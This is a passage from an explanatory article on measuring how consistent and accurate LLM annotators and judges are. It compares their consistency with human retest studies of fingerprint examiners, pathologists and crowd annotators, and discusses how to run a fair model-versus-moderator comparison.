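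Barrie and colleagues mostly tested GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Its labels were fairly stable between runs, but on some tasks, such as guessing how someone voted from a profile that left out party and ideology, alpha fell quickly even with mild rewording of the prompt. A newer model, GPT-4o mini, was no more stable on the voting task, which suggests that the profiles contained too little information. Barrie and colleagues treat an alpha below 0.8 as a reason to investigate, but they don't set a pass mark. They also found that a 2% sample of the data was enough to show the main pattern for most datasets.

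Wording doesn't always matter this much. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three prompting strategies, including one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and attributed little of the variance to the choice among them. An evaluator can't assume that wording will have a large or a small effect on a new task.

### A minimum set-up test

According to Reiter and colleagues, the smallest useful test compares two defensible designs on the same items with the same model. This comparison can show that the labels are sensitive to the design, but not how much they might change. Testing all four combinations of two choices, such as whether instructions are short or full and whether messages are sent singly or in batches, also shows which choice matters. The evaluator should then repeat the test on any other model under consideration, because the same change can have opposite effects on different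 models.

Each design needs about three runs. As *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out, an evaluator with only one run can't separate random noise from real disagreement between designs. The evaluator can reuse the messages from the repeat test, reporting results for borderline and clear ones separately. For each pair of designs, the evaluator counts how many majority labels differ and in which direction, then compares the overall shares.

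All the designs must ask the same question. If one version of the forum's instructions says "insulting or threatening" and another says "rude", the labels ought to differ. The evaluator should also choose the designs before seeing any results, and report all of them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites research in which someone who deliberately picked the model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects.

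### Separating items, runs and designs

Suppose the forum wants to estimate the share of its messages that are abusive. It runs four designs three times each on the same 1,000 randomly chosen messages. These invented figures are the percentages labelled "abusive":

| Design | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, single messages | 19.6 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 20 |
| Full rule, single messages | 16.4 | 15.6 | 16.0 | 16 |
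| Short question, batches of ten | 26.0 | 26.4 | 25.6 | 26 |
| Full rule, batches of ten | 17.6 | 18.4 | 18.0 | 18 |

The forum can split the variance, in squared percentage points, as follows:

1. **Runs.** Within each design, the three results have a variance of 0.16.
2. **Designs.** The four averages have a variance of 18.67. Noise between runs accounts for 0.16/3 of this, or 0.05, which leaves 18.6.
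3. **Items.** For a share of 20% among 1,000 messages, the usual sampling variance is 0.2 × 0.8/1,000, or 1.6 squared points. That figure already includes the 0.16 from runs, which leaves 1.44.

To predict the margin of error for a new plan, the forum divides each variance by the number of things the plan averages over. It divides the design variance by the number of designs, and the item variance by the number of messages divided by 1,000. It divides the run variance by both of those numbers and by the number of runs per design. The last four plans below all use 12,000 labels.

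| Plan | Items | Runs | Designs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 messages, one design, one run | 1.44 | 0.16 | 18.6 | 8.8 points |
| 1,000 messages, one design, 12 runs | 1.44 | 0.01 | 18.6 | 8.8 points |
| 12,000 messages, one design, one run | 0.12 | 0.01 | 18.6 | 8.5 points |
| 3,000 messages, four designs, one run | 0.48 | 0.01 | 4.7 | 4.4 points |
| 1,000 messages, 12 designs, one run | 1.44 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 3.4 points |

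Extra runs barely reduce the margin of error here, and extra messages reduce it only a little more. A report on the 12,000-message plan that counted only sampling error would give a margin of 0.7 points, when the real one is 8.5. Messing also found in simulations that intervals that ignore the choice of prompt and judge miss the right value more often as the number of items grows, because they narrow around a figure that depends on those choices.

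Four designs give only a rough estimate of the variance between designs. If design effects are normally distributed, their standard deviation could be anywhere from about 2.4 to 16 points, so the forum should also report the range, 16% to 26%. If the raw outputs show that the model confuses messages within a batch, the forum should drop the batched designs instead of averaging over them.

The largest source of variance differs between tasks, so Messing recommends a small pilot before the main study. In a safety test where three language models judged chatbots' answers, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts halved the standard error at nine times the cost. A design at 120 times the cost reduced it by only another 5%. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, differences between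 questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so adding questions was the best use of the budget.

### Judges that repeat their mistakes

A set-up test can still miss an error that every design shares, so the labels also need to be checked against an external standard. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 language models as judges, collecting about 541,000 judgments. One of its benchmarks, JudgeBench, has 350 pairs of answers labeled by objective correctness. The table shows four of the judges, all at temperature 0.

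| Judge | Agreement between runs (alpha) | Verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places | Kappa with the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.98 | 36.7% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | 2.0% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.97 | 2.2% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 10.5% | 0.61 |

The first three judges are almost equally repeatable, but Qwen 3 8B is far less accurate than the other two. Swapping the order of the answers exposes the problem without human labels. If only one answer is right, the average error rate over both orders is at least half the share of verdicts that changed, as with disagreement between runs. Qwen 3 8B's average error rate is therefore at least 18%. Passing this check proves little, because a judge that never changes its verdict could still be wrong.

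Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses in advance and had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian school essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Nine models reached the study's standard for consistency with a single scoring, and the other three needed two. For all 12, the correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. But Llama 3.3 70B's scores averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 points below. The correlations don't reflect these gaps, because adding or subtracting the same number of points from every score leaves a correlation unchanged.

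The human scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, with no record of who marked them. They are a weak standard, although the 219-point gap between the two models doesn't depend on them. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays, each marked by two trained people. The two markers' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it.

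Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared the scores that nine human raters and two models small enough to run on a personal computer gave to 300 answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of answers and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%, but Llama was less accurate. Its scores averaged 23 points above the human ones and had a correlation of 0.28 with them, while Qwen's averaged 9.5 points too high and had a correlation of 0.34. Human disagreement can't explain these low correlations, because the average correlation between two raters was 0.97. The two models also agreed more with each other (0.53) than either did with the raters, so agreement between models wasn't a good sign of accuracy either. Both models were old and small, and the answers came from an even weaker model, so these exact figures probably don't apply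 to current systems.

None of these three audits let the judges reason at length before answering. *Reliability without Validity* switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning, Sunkavalli capped replies at 100 tokens, and Reiter and colleagues didn't test step-by-step reasoning in their tweet study. Longer reasoning could make judges less sensitive to order and layout, or add a new source of variation. Reiter and colleagues also didn't train a classifier on their labels, so it isn't known how much of the design effect such a classifier would inherit.

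### Why more runs don't correct a bias

Averaging many runs brings the result closer to the model's long-run average, which may be wrong. In Sunkavalli's data, repeat scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Suppose a model with that much variation scores an essay 189 points too low on average. A single run has a 95% margin of about 85 points. Averaging 100 runs narrows the margin to about 8 points, which makes the score look more trustworthy, but it is still about 189 points too low.

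Taking a majority vote on labels can increase the error rate. Suppose a message is acceptable but a model labels it "abusive" in 70% of runs. The majority label will be wrong 78% of the time with three runs and 92% of the time with 11. Voting across different wordings has the same weakness, since it can't correct a mistake that most of the wordings share. Still, when Liu combined ten wordings, accuracy rose by about 9% and different sets of wordings agreed far more often.

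More runs help when run-to-run noise is a large part of the problem. In Yagubyan's tests, where two judges scored the same answers 50 times, this noise made up 45% of the variance in scores. In Sunkavalli's tests it made up only 8%, while differences in the judges' average severity made up 17% and disagreements between judges about particular essays made up another 14%. Averaging one judge's runs reduces only the run-to-run noise.

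Subtracting the average difference between a model's scores and human scores corrects a constant bias. With 100 human-scored essays, this reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 160. Much of the error remained because the judges also ranked the essays differently from people. With a pass mark of 600, one judge, Amazon's Nova Lite, wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before the correction. Afterward, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of its decisions were still wrong.

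### Choosing the external standard

The choice of standard can change which model looks best. In *Reliability without Validity*, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench. A forum that wants a classifier to match its moderators therefore needs to test it against their verdicts on the forum's own messages, rather than rely on a good result on a public benchmark.

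A classifier can also match many of the labels while measuring the wrong thing. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that judges designed to ignore the quality in question still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections. If most of the abusive messages in the forum's test set contain swear words, a filter that looks only for swear words will score well. The forum can guard against this by adding harmless messages that contain swear words, such as "This damn printer is a piece of trash", and abusive messages that don't, such as "Nobody here would miss you". It can also check how much better the classifier does than the swear-word filter.

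## How consistently people judge the same case twice

Most of the tests described so far use human labels as the standard, but people don't always give the same answer twice either. Researchers have retested students, fingerprint examiners, doctors and paid annotators after intervals of a day to ten months. The share of answers that changed ranges from about 4% to 40%, and much of that variation comes from which cases the researchers chose.

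### Everyday categories

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students twice, about a month apart, whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, such as whether an apple is a fruit. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. The first group answered consistently about typical members, such as chairs as furniture, and about unrelated items, such as cucumbers as furniture. They often changed their answers on items in between, such as bookends. Overall, about 12% of answers changed, according to Verheyen and colleagues. The online textbook chapter *5.2 Nature of Categories* gives a figure of up to 22% for borderline items.

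Hampton, Dubois and Yeh (2006) got much the same result in *Effects of Classification Context on Categorization in Natural Categories*, where 60 students judged 192 items in eight categories twice, three to four weeks apart. About 10% of all answers changed, as did about 18% of answers on items of middling typicality.

The researchers suspected that people change their answers because the question doesn't say what the classification is for. Whether a television is furniture might depend on whether you are decorating a room or planning the electrical sockets. They gave a third of the students no context, a third a technical purpose, such as tax rules, and a third a practical one, such as a shop's stock database. The context made almost no difference, with between 89% and 91% of answers staying the same in all three groups, although the experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point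 effect. The one clear exception was tools in the stock-database story, where the students seem to have pictured the departments of a real shop. This evidence suggests that telling people what a label is for doesn't settle borderline cases unless it also gives them something concrete to go by.

The students were much more consistent with themselves than with one another. On items of middling typicality, about 35% of answers went against the majority, so two students would have differed between 35% and 46% of the time, depending on how evenly each item split the group. When asked again, a single student changed only 18% of answers. Someone who gave their preferred answer 90% of the time would change answers at that rate (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so individual students may have strong preferences even on items that divide the group.

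### Fingerprint examiners

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 professionals about seven months after a first test. Each examiner was given 25 pairs of prints from the first test, without being told that they had seen them before. Each pair contained a print like those left at crime scenes and a cleaner print from a known person. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger. They had chosen hard pairs, and those from different fingers were near-matches found by searching an FBI database covering more than 58 million people.

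The examiner first judged whether the crime-scene print was good enough to use. If it was, the examiner decided that the prints came from the same finger (an identification), that they came from different fingers (an exclusion), or that the comparison was inconclusive. The table covers randomly chosen pairs that the examiner hadn't got wrong the first time. "No conclusion" mainly means an inconclusive comparison or an unusable print.

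| First decision | Number | Repeated | Changed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger: identification | 265 | 236 (89%) | 20 no conclusion, 9 exclusion |
| Same finger: no conclusion | 527 | 479 (91%) | 33 identification, 15 exclusion |
| Different fingers: exclusion | 470 | 426 (91%) | 44 no conclusion |
| Different fingers: no conclusion | 175 | 128 (73%) | 47 exclusion |

The examiners repeated about 90% of their identifications and exclusions. Of the 73 that changed, 64 became "no conclusion". The other nine were correct identifications that became false exclusions, and no exclusion became a false identification.

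Examiners were much less consistent on difficult pairs. They repeated 92% of identifications and 88% of exclusions on pairs they had rated medium or easier, but only 69% and 70% on pairs they had rated difficult or very difficult.

Ulery and colleagues attribute much of this variation to categorical decisions in borderline cases. The amount and clarity of detail in a print vary continuously, but the examiner has to choose one of a few categories. If a print is close to the boundary between two categories, a small difference in what the examiner notices, or in how much detail they require, can change which one they choose.

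Two results support this explanation. First, nearly all the changed decisions were on pairs that other examiners also disagreed about. In the first test, examiners all agreed on whether to make an identification for 257 of the 389 same-finger pairs. At the retest, at least one examiner changed that decision on only two of those 257 pairs, compared with 44 of the other 132. Second, when examiners rated print quality again, they repeated 93% of their "good enough to identify someone" ratings and 85% of their "unusable" ratings, but only 55% of their "good enough only to exclude someone" ratings. That is the middle category, so it has a boundary on each side, and no print got that rating from every examiner.

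The study can't show what changed in an examiner's judgment, because the examiners didn't record which features they relied on. They may have noticed different details the second time, or noticed the same details and applied a different standard. The researchers suggest a further test in which examiners mark up the images.

The retest also included pairs that the examiners had judged wrongly the first time. They repeated none of the 4 false identifications and 68 of the 226 false exclusions (30%). That 30% is well above the 8.8% of same-finger pairs they had wrongly excluded in the first test, so the false exclusions weren't purely random. A different examiner would have made the same false exclusion about 19% of the time, so a second examiner would catch more of these errors than the first examiner looking again.

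Real laboratories may be more consistent than these figures suggest. The examiners couldn't revisit a decision, which they can do in casework, and no colleague checked their conclusions.

### Pathologists and radiologists

Some lung cancer treatments depend on what share of a patient's tumour cells carry a protein called PD-L1. Pathologists stain the tissue, estimate the share by eye and compare it with cut-offs of 1% and 50%. *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer* (Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues, 2026) reports on courses that taught 751 pathologists to do this. Only the about 300 pathologists on the two-day course scored any case twice. They scored 15 cases on the first day and again under new identifiers on the second.

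At the 1% cut-off, 95.9% of the repeat scores fell on the same side as the first score, and at the 50% cut-off 91.4% did. A pathologist who estimates 45% one day and 55% the next changes the label at the 50% cut-off but not at the 1% cut-off. The choice of cases also affects these rates, because half of the course's test cases had a reference score of at least 50%, far above the 1% cut-off.

These figures are probably close to the best possible. The pathologists had just had the same training, and only a day had passed. They also had an incentive to remember their earlier scores, because the full certificate required at least 85% agreement both with those scores and with the experts'.

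Elmore, Elder and colleagues (2018), in *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, found much lower rates for skin biopsies. In total, 118 pathologists read the same glass slides twice, at least eight months apart, and the researchers sorted the diagnoses into five classes, from harmless moles to the more advanced invasive melanomas. The published rates cover only cases that a panel of three experts had judged invasive. Under the staging rules then in force, the pathologists chose the same class both times for 59% of thin melanomas and 74% of more advanced ones. Thin melanomas, like the fingerprint examiners' middle category, have a neighbouring class on each side, whereas the most advanced class has only one.

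The researchers then reclassified the same readings under a new edition of the rules, without re-examining any slides. The new edition moved the main thickness cutoff from 1.0 mm to 0.8 mm and dropped a criterion based on dividing cells, which pathologists may not recognise reliably in thin melanomas. Repeatability rose to 64% and 77%. Some of the increase may come from a changed mix of cases, because the new rules moved 19 cases from the advanced group to the thin group and four the other way.

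Familiarity with the material also seems to matter. Al-Khawari, Athyal and colleagues (2010), in *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, had four radiologists classify each of 65 lung scans as normal or abnormal, then do it again at least six months later. The radiologists changed their verdicts on 11, 14, 15 and 21 scans (17% to 32%). The least consistent of them seldom read chest scans, but with only four readers, this is no more than a hint. The paper's kappas are too high to be consistent with its counts, so the counts are the better guide.

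### Annotators

Researchers who rely on human labels for text rarely check whether labellers give the same item the same label twice. For *Consistency is Key* (2025), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported such a check. In most of those, the labellers saw the repeated items within the same session.

They then ran their own test, in which 16 crowdworkers labelled 50 texts for each of four tasks and labelled them again two weeks later. The researchers had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed. The figures are the percentages of labels that stayed the same.

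| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4 | 68.3 |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2 | 63.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 72.6 | 58.6 |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| All four tasks | 74.2 | 66.7 |

The annotators thus changed about a quarter of their labels. The most consistent annotator matched their own earlier labels 81.5% of the time and the least consistent 67.5%, so a few careless people can't account for the changes. General inattention might explain some of them, but the test included no deliberately clear texts, which would have shown how often people slipped on easy ones.

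Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that self-agreement would distinguish subjective texts, on which people hold firm but different views, from ambiguous ones, on which individuals waver. To test this, two researchers classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications were not clearly related to the agreement rates. The researchers also hardly agreed with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 on the four tasks. The idea may still be right, since the test was small and relied on these poor classifications, but a repeat test alone is not yet enough to establish that a particular text is subjective.

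### One expert and three Sumerian myths

*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared one expert with three language models on a task that leaves more room for interpretation. They each divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment with one of seven functions in the story, such as "contact", "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max each did it ten times.

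The expert divided the myths in similar places each time but often gave the segments different functions. Kappa between the expert's own readings was 0.47 to 0.73 for the segment boundaries, depending on the myth, and only 0.17 to 0.29 for the function labels. The models' label kappas were 0.50 to 0.85, but their runs took place almost at the same time, while the expert's readings were months apart, so the higher values don't show that the models are more reliable readers. Shvets avoids comparing the levels directly for this reason.

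Unlike the fingerprint examiners' changes, the expert's were not concentrated on a few hard passages. In two of the myths, the expert tended to start the same function one step earlier or later than before. Suppose a story runs from contact to exchange to disruption. If a second reading starts each function one segment later, many lines get a new label even though the reader has found the same functions in the same order. A line-by-line kappa counts each of those lines as a disagreement. Shvets noticed this pattern before designing the test for it, so the pattern needs checking on new data.

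Shvets suggests that stable boundaries with unstable labels could help distinguish human annotation from a model's. One expert's annotations can't establish that, especially when the expert also wrote the labelling scheme. On one myth, the gap between Gemini's boundary and label kappas was 0.29, almost the same as the expert's 0.30. Shvets also argues that the long intervals between readings can't explain the expert's gap, because they were the same for boundaries and labels. But the expert might forget labels faster than boundaries, and only a retest after a short interval could rule that out.

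### Comparing the studies

The table compares how often people changed their own answers with how often two people disagreed on the same kind of case. It includes only studies that give both figures for a particular group of cases. The melanoma figures use the newer staging rules, and the range for everyday categories is calculated above.

| Cases | Interval | Same person changed | Two people differed |
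|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday categories, middling typicality | 3–4 weeks | 18% | 35–46% |
| Fingerprint identifications, medium or easier | 7 months | 8% | 15% |
| Fingerprint identifications, difficult | 7 months | 31% | 45% |
| Fingerprint exclusions, medium or easier | 7 months | 12% | 23% |
| Fingerprint exclusions, difficult | 7 months | 30% | 50% |
| More advanced melanomas | at least 8 months | 23% | 31% |
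| Thin melanomas | at least 8 months | 36% | 49% |
| Texts that had divided earlier annotators | 2 weeks | 26% | 33% |

In every row, people disagreed with one another more than with their own earlier answers. If everyone had the same chance of giving each label to a given case, and judged it afresh each time, the two columns would match. The gap between them reflects lasting differences between people, plus any answers that people remembered and repeated. It is widest for everyday categories, where nobody had given the students a common rule. Among the annotators, one person's inconsistency was more than three-quarters as large as the disagreement between two people. Chance contributes a lot to a panel's split vote on a text of that kind, and the same panel might well split differently next month.

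The rows for harder cases shouldn't be ranked against each other, because the studies grouped cases differently. Fingerprint examiners rated the difficulty themselves, Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts based on earlier disagreement, and the melanoma groups are stages of disease rather than levels of difficulty. The labels also range from yes or no to five diagnostic classes.

### Memory, training, fatigue and the interval

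A person who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it without judging the case again, which makes people look more consistent than they are. If the students in the everyday-categories experiment had remembered and repeated a fifth of their answers, the 18% change rate on middling items would correspond to 22.5% among fresh judgments (18/0.8).

Researchers have dealt differently with the possibility that people will remember their earlier answers. McCloskey and Glucksberg warned their students that some items might recur, Hampton and colleagues told theirs not to try to recall earlier answers, and Ulery and colleagues said nothing about the repeats. Al-Khawari and colleagues left at least six months between readings to limit the influence of the first.

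The fingerprint study has the best evidence on how much the interval matters, because examiners also saw some prints twice within the first test, typically a week apart. Examiners changed 7.8% of their decisions about whether a print was good enough for an identification over that short interval, and 10.3% over seven months, so about three-quarters of the inconsistency seen at seven months was already present within days. Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies of language tasks that also found consistency fell as the interval grew, one over a week to a month and the other over a few minutes to a few days.

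People's standards can shift between tests, so a longer wait isn't always better. At the seven-month retest, examiners upgraded 75 prints from "good enough only to exclude someone" to "good enough to identify someone" and downgraded 51. Most of these changes cancel out, but the imbalance suggests the examiners had become slightly more lenient.

Training can raise or lower measured consistency. A shared method helps people apply the same standard twice, but training between the two judgments may lead them to correct an earlier mistake, which counts as an inconsistency. On the PD-L1 course, scores changed from positive to negative somewhat more often than the reverse, by 107 to 73 at the 1% cut-off and by 207 to 171 at the 50% cut-off. Some of these changes may have been corrections that resulted from the training.

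Fatigue and inattention lower consistency even on clear cases. If someone answers at random on 5% of yes-or-no questions, half of those answers will be wrong, and about 5% of their answers to clear questions will change between sessions (2 × 0.025 × 0.975). None of these studies measured fatigue separately, but it can't have been a large factor in the fingerprint examiners' identifications, because they so rarely changed a decision on pairs that had been unanimous. There is no such check for the crowdworkers.

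People who return for a second session may also differ from those who don't. Only 16 of the 30 annotators who began the first task finished both rounds, and they may have been the more conscientious ones. But the fingerprint examiners who took the retest had made more false exclusions in the first test than those who didn't (8.8% against 6.4%).

### Why there is no single human rate

The same judgments can produce different consistency rates, depending on how finely the researcher divides the answers. Fingerprint examiners repeated 89.7% of their quality ratings when researchers considered only whether a print was good enough for an identification. When the researchers split the remaining prints into "good enough only to exclude someone" and "unusable", the figure fell to 84.6%. Elmore and colleagues' published rates also vary with the analysis. For the older staging rules, they quote 63%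 and 83% from their earlier paper on the project but report 59% and 74% in the later one.

The mix of cases has an even larger effect. In everyday categories, about 10% to 12% of answers changed in the two experiments that included many clear items, but 16% changed when Verheyen and colleagues used mostly borderline ones. For fingerprint identifications, the rates in the table imply that examiners would change about 10% of their decisions if one pair in ten were difficult, and about 20% if half were. Averaging the studies wouldn't remove this problem, because the average would still depend on how many hard cases each team included.

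## Whether human consistency is a fair standard

Suppose the forum retests its moderators and finds that they repeat 78% of their labels on borderline messages. Someone might cite that figure for any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the rule on abuse is vague, that a model with a repeat rate of 80% could replace the moderators, or that 78% is good enough for suspending people.

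### Human inconsistency as evidence of vagueness

People can change their answers for reasons other than a vague category. Harvey and colleagues identify five sources of labelling problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. On the forum, a tired moderator might click the wrong button, the rule might not say whether sarcasm counts, or the text might not reveal whether two users are friends. Moderators might also disagree about what is insulting, or recognise a slur only if they belong to the group it targets. A repeat rate of 78% doesn't show which of these problems caused the changes, and each needs a different remedy.

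The evidence for vagueness is stronger when separate groups of judges disagree on the same items. Nakamura and colleagues gave 165 US crowdworkers the same instructions as their own coders. Disagreement among the workers was 10 percentage points higher on texts the coders had disagreed on than on the other texts, and 14 points higher on the texts with the least agreement among language models than on those with the most. Carelessness alone would affect easy texts too, so the difficulty probably lies in the texts or the instructions. The comparison can't show which, because everyone had the same instructions.

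Some human inconsistency may come from faulty instructions. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people and models on whether "they" refers to one person or several. The model Kimi K3 was more accurate than people generally were, but the people's lower scores were related to an inconsistency in the annotation scheme. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, the researchers couldn't tell whether annotators had looked for explicit or implied opinions. They concluded that the guidelines must specify which.

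It also helps to ask people for more than a yes or no. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) had 117 people answer questions from nine AI benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100, then state their confidence separately. One statement that the benchmark labelled "unsupportive" got an average supportiveness rating of 69. A moderator who confidently rates a message about halfway between acceptable and abusive has probably found a borderline case, but one who has no confidence in that rating may lack information.

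Human inconsistency can support a claim that a category is vague if it occurs mainly on borderline items and persists after the forum has clarified the rule and supplied any missing facts.

### The double-standard argument

The best-known version of this argument is about transparency. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. A parallel argument about consistency would be that a model is consistent enough to use if it repeats its labels as often as experts do. Pathologists change their classification of about a third of thin melanomas on a second reading. If a hospital accepts that from them, it seems unfair to reject a model for changing its labels equally often.

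Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that people and AI systems can be equally transparent yet work very differently. On Hill's account, people's hidden reasoning is fairly stable, uniform and safe, whereas AI systems are diverse and change quickly. Zerilli and colleagues point out that people are biased too, and suggest that compulsory software upgrades could serve the same purpose as continuing education for professionals. Hill answers that AI may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect. The claim that people are uniform is doubtful for borderline judgments, on which experts often disagree. But Hill's main point also applies to consistency, because two judges who repeat their own answers equally often can make quite different mistakes.

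*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) reports agreement among seven models and among people on whether descriptions of other cultures included six features, such as synchronised singing. Average kappa was 0.23 between models and 0.57 between people, and the gap was widest on the features people found easiest. For synchronised singing, kappa was 0.27 between models and 0.92 between people. A test of mostly hard features would have made the models look much closer to people.

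A defender of the human standard can reply that evaluators can measure such differences by reporting easy and hard items separately and recording which way the labels change. The objection is then a reason to compare machines with people in more detail, but it doesn't rule out the comparison.

Another argument for the human standard is that demanding perfect consistency may favor models that give rigid answers to open questions. A model chosen for its consistency might call the "genius" message abusive every time, even where a thoughtful moderator would hesitate. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) similarly argues that algorithms follow predetermined rules and can't adapt to novel or marginal circumstances as people can.

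But a moderator who leaves the message up after learning that the users are friends is adapting to the facts of the case, which a model doesn't do when it leaves the message up because of a different random draw. The forum can also record its uncertainty by storing a probability with each label, as described earlier.

The rigidity argument is stronger when the aim is to model human opinion. Ying and colleagues distinguish "human-level" systems, which match people's accuracy, from "human-like" ones, which also reproduce their patterns of uncertainty and error. Human-like variation may be the goal for judgments about humour or morality, which may have no single correct answer. When a question does have a correct answer, copying people's errors may be counterproductive.

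### Reasons to expect more of machines

Human inconsistency may be a fault too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) notes that even the same judge may decide two identical cases differently. A defendant who got the harsher decision would have reason to object, even if such inconsistency is normal. Still, nobody knows how to remove this fault, and the realistic alternative to the model is the judges a court actually has, so their inconsistency matters when choosing who should decide.

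Machines can also often be made more repeatable cheaply. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) had the model Gemma 4 31B score every message in a set of group discussions three times, then combined the results. The model's total scores were already very consistent between runs, with a reliability coefficient of 0.95 for groups, where 1 is perfect. Having people score everything three times would cost far more. If a model labels a message "abusive" in 80% of runs, taking the majority of three runs cuts the chance that two results disagree from 32% to 19%, so it would make little sense to accept the 32% just because moderators do no better.

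The forum should make such easy improvements in consistency, but a model that gives the same answer every time may still be wrong, so greater consistency isn't evidence that its labels are better than the moderators'.

One model's errors can also recur across a very large number of decisions. Suppose 1,000 messages a month contain a harmless slang phrase, and ten moderators share them equally. If one moderator always reads the phrase as a threat, 100 messages get the wrong label, and any of the other nine would correct them on appeal. If one model labels all the messages and makes the same mistake, all 1,000 get the wrong label, and running the model again won't correct them. The moderator and the model are equally repeatable on these messages, but the model's mistake affects ten times as many of them.

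On the other hand, a single correction could fix all 1,000 labels. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* argues that algorithms are easier than judges to fix and to assess for bias, and more accountable if they are transparent and public. These advantages depend on someone checking the labels. A forum that rents a closed model can rewrite the model's instructions but can't inspect or repair the model itself.

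### What a matched comparison needs

To compare a model with the people it might replace, an evaluator should give both the same items. If people can't judge every item, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend at least matching the two sets on their main features, including difficulty. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) reports that a panel of language models agreed with the original experts more closely than a second human panel did. But the models' result covers 300 case diagnoses, while the second human panel scored only 30 cases. If those 30 were unusually hard, that alone would make the human panel look worse.

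The moderators and the model must also get the same instructions. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people were less likely to say that an outfit broke a dress code than to say that it had the features the code prohibited. If the forum asks moderators whether a message breaks a rule but asks the model whether it contains an insult, it is giving them different tasks. They should also see the same thread and user history.

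Whether a language model or a second person agrees more with someone's labels can depend on the answer options. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compared one person's labels with a language model's and with a second person's. With two options, kappa was 0.76 for the model and 0.68 for the second person. With five options, it was 0.42 for the model and 0.45 for the second person, although the paper also gives 0.54 for the two people.

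Both the people and the model need a retest, because two people usually disagree more often than one person changes an answer. For thin melanomas, two pathologists disagreed 49% of the time, and a single pathologist changed the diagnosis 36% of the time. A model that changed 40% of its answers would be less repeatable than the pathologists, but it would look better than them if the evaluator compared it with the 49% rate.

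The report should state the interval between tests. A provider may update its model between tests, so the forum should retest the model after the same interval as the moderators, as well as on the same day. Cowley and colleagues also recommend randomising the order of items, avoiding unnecessary fatigue and including a few easy items to check attention. Without these precautions, a tired or distracted panel could answer so inconsistently that the model is held to a very low standard.

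The evaluator should then report the results by stratum, since the forum might test its moderators on a set in which 40% of messages are borderline and a model on a set in which only 10% are.

| | Moderators | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Clear messages: labels repeated | 98% | 97.5% |
| Borderline messages: labels repeated | 78% | 72% |
| Overall, on the set each was given | 90% | 95% |
| Overall, if 10% of messages were borderline | 96% | 95% |
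| Overall, if 40% of messages were borderline | 90% | 87% |

The moderators' overall rate is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 78%, or 90%, and the model's is 0.9 × 97.5% + 0.1 × 72%, or about 95%. The model's rate is five points higher only because its set was easier. It is less repeatable on both kinds of message, so the moderators would have the higher rate if both were tested on the same mix. Reporting kappa wouldn't solve the problem, because kappa also depends on the mix of items.

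The results for each stratum need confidence intervals too. If the moderators and the model each judged 200 borderline messages twice, the six-point gap would have a standard error of about four points, assuming the moderators' changes of answer were unrelated to the model's. The forum would need a little over 400 borderline messages to make the gap twice its standard error.

### The alternative annotator test

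Repeat rates don't show whether a model could do a moderator's job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether a model represents a group's judgments about as well as one of its members does. It works as follows:

1. At least three people and the model label the same random sample of items. Between 50 and 100 items are usually enough.
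2. The evaluator sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether that person or the model agrees with more of the remaining people.
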